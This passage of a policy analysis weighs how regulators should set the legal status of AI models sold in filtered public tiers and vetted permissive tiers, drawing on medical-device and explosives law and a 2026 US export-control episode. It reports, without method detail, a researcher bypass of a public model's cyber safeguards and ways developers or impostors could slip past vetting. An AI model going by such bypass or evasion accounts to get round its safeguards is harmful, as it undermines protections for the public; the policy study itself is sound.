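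This record also covers only one company over a few months. OpenAI has kept GPT-5.6-Cyber inside Daybreak Red since August, and it tightened the cyber limits on its GPT-6.2 models. In the EU, the regulator already gets notice before training begins because of the compute threshold. Early warning from a restricted launch would be most useful where no such threshold applies, or where a developer has built a very capable model with too little compute to reach it.

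### A safe public face

A company might offer a free, heavily filtered chatbot but make nearly all its money by licensing an unfiltered version of the same model to 3,000 security contractors. Under the public-tier rule, its status would depend on the chatbot. The company could add filters until the chatbot fell below the legal limit and still sell the unfiltered version. If it closed the chatbot, the rule would have no public version to apply to, as with Mythos Preview before June, so a law of this kind would need a separate provision for models with only vetted users.

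In *Same model, different safeguards*, Nachez describes Anthropic's safeguards as the commercial boundary between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic applies them as a setting when the model runs, so it does not have to train two models. Nachez is writing about products and prices and does not propose a rule for designation. But his description helps explain why a regulator might not want a model's status to depend on that setting, which a developer could change without training another model.

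There is no sign that Anthropic set up its tiers to avoid regulation. It advertises Mythos 5's hacking scores and says that Fable's cautious filters frustrate some paying users. The tiers also would not exempt it from the EU's systemic-risk status, because the Commission does not accept mitigations as a ground for exclusion. The avoidance argument is best understood as a warning to legislators considering a public-tier rule.

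Developers could also find ways around the least-restricted-tier rule. A developer close to the limit could decline to open a vetted tier, which would put the people who defend networks at some disadvantage. Or it could divide the permissions among several programs, one for finding flaws, another for writing exploits and a third for moving through a network after breaking in. No single version would carry out a whole attack, and each might stay under the limit. The regulator could respond by considering the programs together, but under capability-based designation the developer would gain nothing by dividing them.

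### The precedent in medical device law

EU law on medical devices already has a similar rule. The law sorts devices into four classes, from class I for low risk to class III for high risk, and devices in higher classes need more scrutiny from an independent certification body before they go on sale. Under Annex VIII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), if several rules apply to a device, the strictest one decides its class. A device that is not meant mainly for one part of the body is classified by its "most critical specified use". The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Classification of medical devices* tells manufacturers to classify a device with several uses by its highest-risk use.

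The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices* (2021), for example, puts a wound dressing that acts only as a barrier in class I. It puts a dressing for severe wounds in a higher class, even though that dressing also acts as a barrier. The manufacturer cannot lower the class by showing that many buyers use the dressing like an ordinary plaster. By analogy, a developer that sells one model for both homework and authorised hacking should get the status appropriate to hacking, even if almost all its customers are students.

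The precedent supports one part of the argument, that harmless uses do not offset a dangerous use the seller itself offers, even if the dangerous use is uncommon.

But device law classifies a device by its intended uses, so the class stays the same if a doctor uses the device in a way its manufacturer did not intend. The one exception the Medical Device Coordination Group allows is that a manufacturer must reassess the device if normal clinical practice shifts so far that the intended purpose and class change. Anthropic intends Mythos for authorised security work, and a customer who attacked a hospital with it would be misusing it. The most critical specified use would be something like penetration testing. The as-if reading goes much further, since the class would depend on what criminals could do with a version that the developer does not offer them.

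The precedent also weakens the argument that Fable and Mythos should share a status because they share weights. The same polymer film can be a class IIa dressing if the manufacturer sells it to manage conditions inside a wound, or class I if it only holds a tube in place. Anthropic could argue that Fable and Mythos are likewise made from the same material but sold for different purposes. To rely on the precedent, a regulator would first have to establish that they are one product with two uses. The Commission's broad definition of a model establishes this in EU AI law, but device law does not.

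Even a single device can be assessed in parts. A simple wound drainage system has a tube that enters the body, which is in class IIa, and outer tubing and a collector, which are in class I. The manufacturer may apply class IIa to the whole system or have the parts assessed separately. NSF's *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026) describes an April 2026 revision of the guidance as mainly clarification, so these examples probably still reflect how regulators think.

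Vetting also has a partial parallel in device law. Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator, explains in *Intended purpose and classification* that the risk class of an in vitro diagnostic device, which tests samples such as blood, depends partly on the intended users and the expertise they need. It distinguishes devices for lay people from those for laboratory professionals. These rules address mistakes by untrained users, whereas vetting for Mythos mostly addresses bad intentions, but in both cases restricting the users can affect the risk. On this point, device law is closer to the actual-users reading.

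### A substitute for measuring capability

Most of the arguments for the rule are arguments for measuring what the weights can do, but a regulator may not be able to measure this. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was left out of testing before Mythos 5.1 was released, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The institute tested the next version, but an agency that depends on a developer's cooperation cannot count on getting it every time.

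When a model has a permissive tier, some evidence of its capabilities becomes public even if regulators don't test it. Nachez reports that by early June the first 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview. According to Business Standard, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. Officials could conclude from results like these that a model was unusually good at finding flaws. The counts are rough measures of capability, since they depend on how much software people scanned and an older model might have found some of the same flaws, but the regulator could ask customers about both.

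A high score from the least-restricted tier is enough to show that a model is highly capable, because the model's full capability is at least as high as that score. A low score shows very little, since the tier's remaining safeguards may be lowering it. A law could therefore designate any model whose permissive version crosses the limit, but it should not clear a model because it has no permissive version or because its permissive versions score low.

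The designation would also have to remain if the developer later withdrew the permissive tier. Otherwise a company could sell that tier for a year and withdraw it shortly before a review, while keeping the same weights on its servers. The regulator would still need the power to demand test results from a version without safeguards, to cover dangers that no tier reveals, as with biology on the day Fable 5 came out.

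## The argument for judging a model by its public tier

The argument for the public-tier rule is that large-scale harm depends on how many people can misuse a model, and nearly all users are in the public tier. Tests of a version without safeguards show what the model could do in anyone's hands, but almost nobody has that version. The few who have a more permissive version passed checks to get it, and those checks are a safeguard just as a filter is. On this view, the public version should set the model's designation, and lawmakers should deal with vetted access through separate rules.

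This argument combines ideas from different sources. The EU's user counts in Annex XIII reflect the point about numbers, and OpenAI and Anthropic cite their checks to defend their vetted programs. Neither company appears to have proposed that the public version should determine a model's legal status.

### Reach and its limits

For many harms the point about numbers is hard to dispute. A person who uses a chatbot to write scam messages does a limited amount of damage, so the total depends mostly on how many such people there are. Vetted programs are small. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*

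But a few skilled people can do great harm. Suppose that, in the earlier example with invented figures, each success in the vetted tier did 100 times as much damage as one in the public tier. The public tier would then remain the bigger source of risk only if fewer than one vetted user in 900,000 were malicious. Probably no check of identity papers and job histories is that reliable.

Vetted programs also select for skill. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for security customers, lists staff certifications in offensive security among the evidence an organisation can offer to get Red Team Access. This is a sensible way to identify real testing firms, but it means the least filtered answers go to people who know how to use them. These people may also need the model less, since an expert who could already write an exploit mostly gains speed.

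The point about reach is therefore much stronger for fraud than for biological weapons or attacks on power grids. Laws on frontier models mostly address these rarer, more severe harms, so a defender of the public-tier rule has to rely mainly on the quality of the vetting.

### Vetting as a safeguard

A regulator who gives a developer credit for the filters on its public version should, to be consistent, also give some credit for vetting, which blocks people rather than requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why vetting may suit security work better than filtering. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" looks the same whether the sender wants to repair the code or attack it. Vetting can establish who the sender works for and which systems they may test.

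Some tiers depend on vetting more than others. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Opus 5.5 on a 50-task security benchmark. For users without approval, Anthropic's safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. A malicious customer with Defense Access would still have to defeat most of the filters. Under Red Team Access, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic approved the right people and notices if one of them misbehaves.

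When vetting fails, it also tends to fail more completely than a filter. Someone who gets one harmful answer past a filter has to get past it again with the next request, while a criminal with approval can keep asking until somebody notices. Some checks are light. Fernholz reports that Max Justicz, who runs technology at the startup Charge Robotics and studies security as a hobby, said he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. Justicz used his access responsibly, but a licence doesn't show how an applicant intends to use theirs.

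Vetting customers does not stop a thief from copying the weights. The public-tier rule can leave those weights with only light security duties, so the separate rules for vetted access would also have to cover weight security, even though every tier may share the same weights.

### What an approval would cost the developer

The public-tier rule looks better once developers' likely reactions to the least-restricted-tier rule come into the picture. Suppose a model's public version is below the legal limit and its permissive version is above it. On the as-if reading, approving the first hospital brings the designation and all its costs. Write D for what the designation costs the developer each year, b for what it gains each year from an approved customer, and n for the number of approved customers. Opening the vetted tier pays only if:

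- n × b > D

If D is $5 million and b is $20,000 (both figures are invented), the developer needs more than 250 customers to make a profit. A trial with 50 hospitals and water companies would lose $4 million a year, so the developer might refuse them or make them wait until more had applied. Once the developer passes 250, each further approval brings in $20,000 and doesn't affect the model's status. The least-restricted-tier rule would therefore discourage small, careful programs without restraining large ones.

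The developer could also keep the permissive version for its own staff, whose use does not count as an access tier. It would then have a powerful hacking tool that no hospital could use, and defenders would have to ask the company to scan their code.

No event in 2026 directly tests this prediction, because neither the EU nor California made a model's status depend on who got approval. Both companies expanded their vetted programs that year, but they also had commercial reasons to do so. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Where demand is that strong, b is large and the designation deters less. The effect would probably be greatest for smaller developers with models near the limit.

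Capability-based designation would also avoid the problem, because the model would have its status before any hospital applied, and approving a hospital would not change that status. The argument from incentives is a good reason to reject the as-if reading, but not a reason to prefer the public-tier rule to capability-based designation.

### What defenders gained in 2026

These incentives matter only if vetted access does defenders some good. The largest figure, Anthropic's count of 129,000 verified flaws, comes from a survey of some Glasswing partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 flaws, and that more than 33,000 of the combined total have so far been rated high or critical. Outsiders can check little of this, because companies normally keep a flaw secret until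 they have fixed it. The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized an earlier Glasswing report, complaining that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

Results from individual partners are easier to interpret. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla, trying out Mythos Preview on Firefox 150, discovered 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them. With Opus 4.6, Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The Firefox comparison comes closest to measuring what the restricted model added, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

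The evidence from OpenAI's customers is more anecdotal. Justicz had GPT-5.6 Sol, under Daybreak Blue, examine code in which he had once found a flaw, and asked it to find another at least as serious. Two hours later he had a vulnerability that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, has fixed it. The security firm SpecterOps, in a statement that OpenAI published, says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not completed after weeks of occasional effort.

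Some of the most impressive results came from developers' own use of their models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the model found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox and produced working exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel. OpenAI also sent software maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Mozilla has since patched the Firefox flaws, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux*. These results help defenders, but OpenAI could have achieved them without approving any customers.

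Anthropic's scans of open-source software are similar, and repairs there are far behind. By 22 May the volunteers and companies that maintain the software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records by 2 November, of which 217 had the status "fixed". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and is openly sceptical of Glasswing. The records probably miss some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. But several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, so incomplete records don't fully explain the backlog. Claude and the maintainers also disagree about severity. Among the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing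 Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| Result | Who used the model | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 129,000 verified flaws, April to July | Glasswing partners | Anthropic, from a survey of some partners |
| 271 flaws found and fixed in Firefox 150 | Mozilla | Published by Anthropic |
| One severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, now fixed | A Daybreak Blue user | The user, speaking to a journalist |
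| 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws patched by May | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 217 of 37,966 findings marked fixed by November | Anthropic | VulnCheck, from Anthropic's records |

The backlog gives some support to vetted access. A company that scans its own code can start repairs immediately, while a volunteer has to deal with a stranger's report. Anthropic makes this point about Claude Security, whose users patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but they used Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. Human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings from OpenAI's Codex Security as fixed, but OpenAI does not attribute them to vetted users alone. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes by November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, but Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) credits AI tools in general.

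Vetted access therefore helped some defenders a good deal, but except in Firefox's case there is little evidence of how much more they achieved than they would have with public models. Delay is risky in any case. The developers of OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen a second researcher independently find a bug that AI tools had already identified. A hospital's software supplier that waits six months for access can't assume that nobody else will find the flaws in its software in the meantime.

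### The precedent in explosives law

The EU already has different rules for the public and for professionals on chemicals that people can turn into bombs. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 bars the public from buying certain explosives precursors above set concentrations. For hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant, the limit is 12% by weight. A business that needs a stronger solution for its work can buy one.

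Professionals still face checks. The seller must ask for proof of identity, details of the buyer's business and the intended use, consider whether that use fits the business, and keep the information for 18 months. It must also report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, to the authorities within 24 hours. Professional users have the same deadline for reporting significant thefts and losses. Member states may license private individuals to buy some of the substances at higher strengths, after considering each applicant's need and background, including any criminal record. A hobbyist like Justicz would have to live in a member state that offers such a licence and persuade a public authority to grant it.

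The parallel is attractive because Fable resembles the weak solution that anyone can buy, and Mythos resembles the strong one. The law lets a hospital have the strong solution without treating everyone else as though they had it too.

But hydrogen peroxide is on the EU's restricted list because of what the strong solution can do, and it stays on the list even though shops sell a weak solution. The regulation therefore supports setting different conditions for different buyers, but gives much less support to basing a model's status on its public version. A chemical also runs out, and a seller may notice if a hairdresser orders far more than one salon needs. One AI account can supply help indefinitely, so the developer has to keep monitoring it after the sale.

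In both cases the seller does the checking and profits from the sale. The explosives regulation addresses this conflict by prescribing the checks and requiring member states to inspect and punish sellers, whereas AI developers write their own criteria. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. A developer might approve a doubtful customer who pays well, or turn down a security firm that competes with its own products. Anthropic publishes what applicants must show and reviews Specialized Access with the US government, but it makes most of the decisions alone. A regulator has little reason to count vetting as a safeguard unless someone other than the developer can inspect it.

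Government customers are a harder problem. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO had access to Mythos Preview. The explosives regulation counts public bodies with a professional need as professional users, but the AI Act excludes systems supplied exclusively for defence or national security. If the public version sets the status and the separate rules do not apply to such customers, the most permissive version of all could be left uncovered. A defender of the rule can reply that governments answer to courts and parliaments. That is more reassuring when an agency is protecting its own networks than when it is secretly attacking someone else's. To cover the government version, lawmakers would have to put the duties on the developer, which remains subject to civilian law for its other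 products.

### When a vetted tier becomes public

A vetted tier can also grow so broad that "vetted" no longer describes it. Glasswing started with about 50 organisations and added 150 in June. By October Anthropic was offering Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, to individuals on ordinary paid plans. Applicants need a government photo ID, a description of their security work and possibly a selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The tier has no default limit on users, and on the Team plan approval covers everyone in the organisation's account, whether or not they do security work. OpenAI also said in May that it expected access to broaden as its checks improved.

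A law could set a maximum size. One way to choose it is to ask how likely the tier is to contain at least one malicious person. If each of N users has an independent chance m of being malicious, the probability is:

- 1 − (1 − m)^N

With m at one in 100,000, the probability is about 1% for 1,000 users, 10% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000. If the vetting is ten times worse, a tier reaches the same probabilities with a tenth as many users. A limit of 10,000, the number of business users at which the EU presumes a high market impact, would be defensible but somewhat arbitrary, because no developer has published m. A lower limit would make sense for a tier with almost no filters, such as Red Team Access. The law would also have to count individual users, not just organisations, because Anthropic allows up to 75 users per organisation under Red Team Access, so 1,000 approved organisations could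 have 75,000 users.

Size can still mislead, because a limit of 10,000 users would treat 50,000 screened employees of power companies as the general public and miss a tier of 800 that anybody with a driver's licence could join. A better test would be how hard it is for a stranger with bad intentions to get in. A regulator could send in test applications with plausible false stories, much as inspectors send teenagers into shops to buy alcohol. If most of them succeeded, the tier should count as public whatever its size. The regulator could also compare the effort of getting in with the effort of defeating the public filters. The UK's AI Security Institute spent about two days getting Fable 5 to complete several steps of a malicious task. A false application, however, also requires a convincing identity and leaves a trail.

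On this test, Red Team Access is clearly a vetted tier, and Defense Access is close to the boundary between vetted and public. Counting Defense Access as public might not change much at first, because its filters blocked all but four of the 50 benchmark tasks with Opus 5.5. But Anthropic is still reducing how often approved customers are blocked, so a regulator would need to repeat the measurement as the filters change.

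Any limit gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If the limit is 10,000 users, a developer with 9,999 may turn away the next hospital, although thousands of defenders already have access. If a tier's vetted status instead depends on how easily impostors get in, the developer can keep that status by checking applicants more carefully, without turning away genuine hospitals.

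## How the US government treated two tiers of one model in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had to deal with both a public tier and a vetted tier of the same model. Anthropic released the two tiers, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. By Friday night it had switched both off to comply with a government order. Over the next three weeks the department let them return in stages, starting with the version that had fewer safeguards.

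### The order of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before supplying either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. It applied even inside the United States, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's foreign employees.

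American citizens in the United States needed no licence for either model. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone and kept older models such as Opus 4.8 running.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The order's legal basis was uncertain because, as Mayer Brown points out, Commerce said in three opinions between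 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying code or technology. Neither Fable nor Mythos customers receive the weights, so the same doubt applied to both tiers.

The order set the same terms for both tiers, but they were much harder to comply with for a public tier. About 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Employers usually know their employees' nationalities, so with some time Anthropic could have applied for licences one customer at a time. It could not do that for Fable, which it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. For a model sold to the public, a licence requirement for foreigners amounts to a ban unless the developer checks every user's nationality.

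### Two reported reasons

Lutnick did not explain in the letter what had prompted the order. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report that Kim (2026) relays in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Officials, Anthropic and journalists have since offered two more specific explanations, one about Fable and one about Mythos.

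The explanation for Fable's treatment is that the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a White House official who told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of talks.

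Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without describing the threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. Sacks describes a demand about Fable alone, so the two sides disagree even about which tiers the government wanted withdrawn.

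The explanation concerning Mythos comes from Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, which reported fears that an organisation with links to China had used the model. Semafor could not establish which organisation it was or how it gained access. The organisation may have used the earlier Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 was only three days old.

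A way past Fable's safeguards is a reason to restrict the public tier, but a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted customers, whose version had its cyber filters lifted from the start. Officials would have reason to check those customers if there was a leak to China, but a leak has much less to do with Fable, whose answers on hacking came from Opus 4.8. Together, the two reasons would justify an order covering both products. Either one alone explains only half of the order, unless officials regarded Fable and Mythos as a single dangerous model regardless of its filters.

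The government's testimony does not settle which it was. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reports. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, but said the law does not require such a review for letters of this kind.

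The US government treated the two products the same on 12 June, but this is weak evidence about which rule, if any, officials had in mind. Both products would always have the same status under capability-based designation or the as-if reading of the least-restricted-tier rule. The public-tier rule could have produced the same result if officials believed that Fable's safeguards had failed, because the public would then have had something close to Mythos.

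### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other models. In its tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and likewise found no risks beyond those other public models already posed, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

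Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different terms in the expected-harm formula. Anthropic's evidence is about the harm per success, h, which is small if older models give the same help. The officials seem to have worried more about the success rate, s, and about whether the next bypass would expose more. A harmless bypass shows that the filters have gaps, but it is little evidence of what the next one would expose. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

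Its best argument was that no developer can currently prevent every narrow bypass, so a government that recalled a model over one would, if consistent, stop nearly all new releases. Anyone drafting a public-tier rule faces the same difficulty. If the law tolerates no failures, the regulator ends up ignoring the public version's filters and judging it as though it were the permissive one. The law has to state how much failure is acceptable, and the June order did not.

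Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet those criteria.

### Mythos 5 returns first

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had led the talks. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach people other than its approved users, and Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

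He did not mention Fable 5, so its licence requirement stayed in force. The list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get access to either model.

The department accepted R(permissive version, listed organisations) before it accepted R(safeguarded version, general public). This order fits the actual-users reading. Under the as-if reading, Mythos 5 should have returned last.

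Some invented figures show why Fable was the harder case. Suppose the 100 listed institutions have 50 users each, one user in 100,000 is malicious, each malicious user makes one harmful request a year, and 90% of those requests succeed. That gives 0.045 harmful successes a year. If Fable has 200 million users and one in a million is malicious, its 200 malicious users would produce fewer successes than the listed institutions only if the filters let through fewer than about one in 4,400 harmful requests, or 0.023%. Anthropic's published tests of these filters and similar ones gave failure rates between 0.002% and 5%, so officials could not tell whether Fable's filters met that threshold.

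Officials could be more confident about Mythos 5, because its safety depended on the customer list rather than on the filters that Amazon's researchers got past. If officials distrusted a customer, they could leave it off the list. Fable had no such simple remedy, because the developer has to rework a doubtful filter and somebody else then has to test it.

The terms also meant that a foreign engineer at a listed power company could use Mythos 5 without a licence but would still have needed one for Fable 5. Risk cannot explain this difference, because Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards, and safeguards would not make the engineer more dangerous. The difference had no practical effect, because Anthropic had switched Fable off, but it suggests that Lutnick was releasing whatever the department had finished reviewing and had not ranked the tiers by danger. Mythos may also have come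 first because infrastructure operators needed it most urgently. Wingrove and Metz see a more deliberate policy, and take Fable's continued restriction as a sign that the government was wary of making the technology broadly available even with Anthropic's limits. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the staged return as mirroring Anthropic's own sequence of a vetted release followed by a public one.

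### The controls end on 30 June

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He cited three commitments by Anthropic, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The commitments, none of which is specific to one tier, were to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

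Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable, the public tier. Anthropic says it blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more of ordinary users' harmless coding work. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick, in a public post, described the preceding two weeks as work to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

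The new classifier may not have been decisive. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce unit that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong. If they thought the old safeguards were that strong, the commitments and the daily talks probably mattered at least as much as the new classifier. Stamos, whom *Fable 6 The Return of the King* quotes, infers that the whole intervention was unnecessary. That doesn't quite follow, because CAISI may have formed its view of the old safeguards only after 12 June. The report of CAISI's opinion also comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in sharing it.

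Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
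- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

The Amazon bypass would score low on this scale's first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A regulator applying a public-tier rule could use such a scale to decide when a filter failure should affect a model's status. But companies that sell models are writing the scale, and Anthropic proposes to use it to decide its own response, so the regulator would need to choose the passing score.

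Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 took longer, even though the licence requirement no longer applied to it. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access for its other American and international partners, and on 9 July Quartz (2026) still described the model as restricted to a narrow set of American organisations. The more permissive version therefore reached some users before Fable 5 did, but took longer to reach all its intended users. After the legal controls ended, the government apparently kept some informal influence over the vetted tier's customer list, which it did not need for a public product.

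### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. Two White House offices had asked it to hold back the wider launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that they did so because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. About 20 customers got access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared their names with the government, which gave feedback.

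The arrangement resembled the Mythos list, except that the cyber safeguards stayed in place for partners. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI describes the refusal training, real-time classifiers and account reviews that applied during the preview, and warns partners that these might block legitimate work. OpenAI kept testing the safeguards during the preview, while CAISI did its own evaluation. The company released Sol to the public on 9 July.

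| Release | Safeguards | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | Cyber filters lifted | More than 100 listed US institutions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 26 June | Public safeguards, still under test | About 20 partners |
| Fable 5, from 1 July | Public safeguards plus a new classifier | Anyone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 9 July | Public safeguards | Anyone |

The list of users was a substitute for safeguards on Mythos 5, while on Sol it was a temporary addition to them, useful mainly until the government decided how well they worked. An access list can therefore be a permanent condition on a permissive version or a trial period for a public one, and a law would need different rules for ending each.

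Officials intervened because of what Sol could do, although OpenAI had judged that the model did not reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. They seem to have allowed its release because the evidence about its safeguards satisfied them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that federal reviewers raised concerns and the company resolved them, according to Quartz. What OpenAI could do next depended on the version of the model and who its users were.

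The preview also covered Terra and Luna, the two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, so capability alone is a weak explanation for withholding Terra. OpenAI may simply have wanted to launch the family together.

OpenAI called its restraint a response to a request, whereas Anthropic had faced a legal order with penalties. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because OpenAI made its decision two weeks after a competitor lost its best products overnight. In his July testimony, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Altman objected publicly to the government "picking the customers", but accepted that extensive testing was reasonable.

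### Licences for people, without a status for the model

None of this was a regulatory designation. The June order barred Anthropic from supplying certain people without a licence. The commitments of 30 June look more like the duties that come with a designation, but they are one company's promises, made in exchange for the withdrawal of an order. As reported, the letters set no threshold of compute, capability or user numbers that would extend the same terms to the next model. According to *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, Anthropic released Sonnet 5 around the same time, apparently without waiting for approval.

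It is unclear whether the government accepts that it approved anything. When Sol was released publicly, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had publicly claimed to have approved Fable 5.

Critics have called this an improvised licensing system. Roytburg and Nolan report the objection that officials can favour some companies over others when there are no published criteria or right of appeal. The risk was plausible in Anthropic's case because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Nobody outside the talks can check why one hospital or bank was on the Mythos list and another was not.

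When officials had to treat two versions of a model separately under pressure, they found it easier to check a list of customers than a set of filters. The episode is useful evidence of how officials behave in that situation, but it does little to show that their approach is the right way to set a model's status, because they published no risk assessment, changed position twice in 18 days and may have been influenced by the negotiations as much as by the danger.

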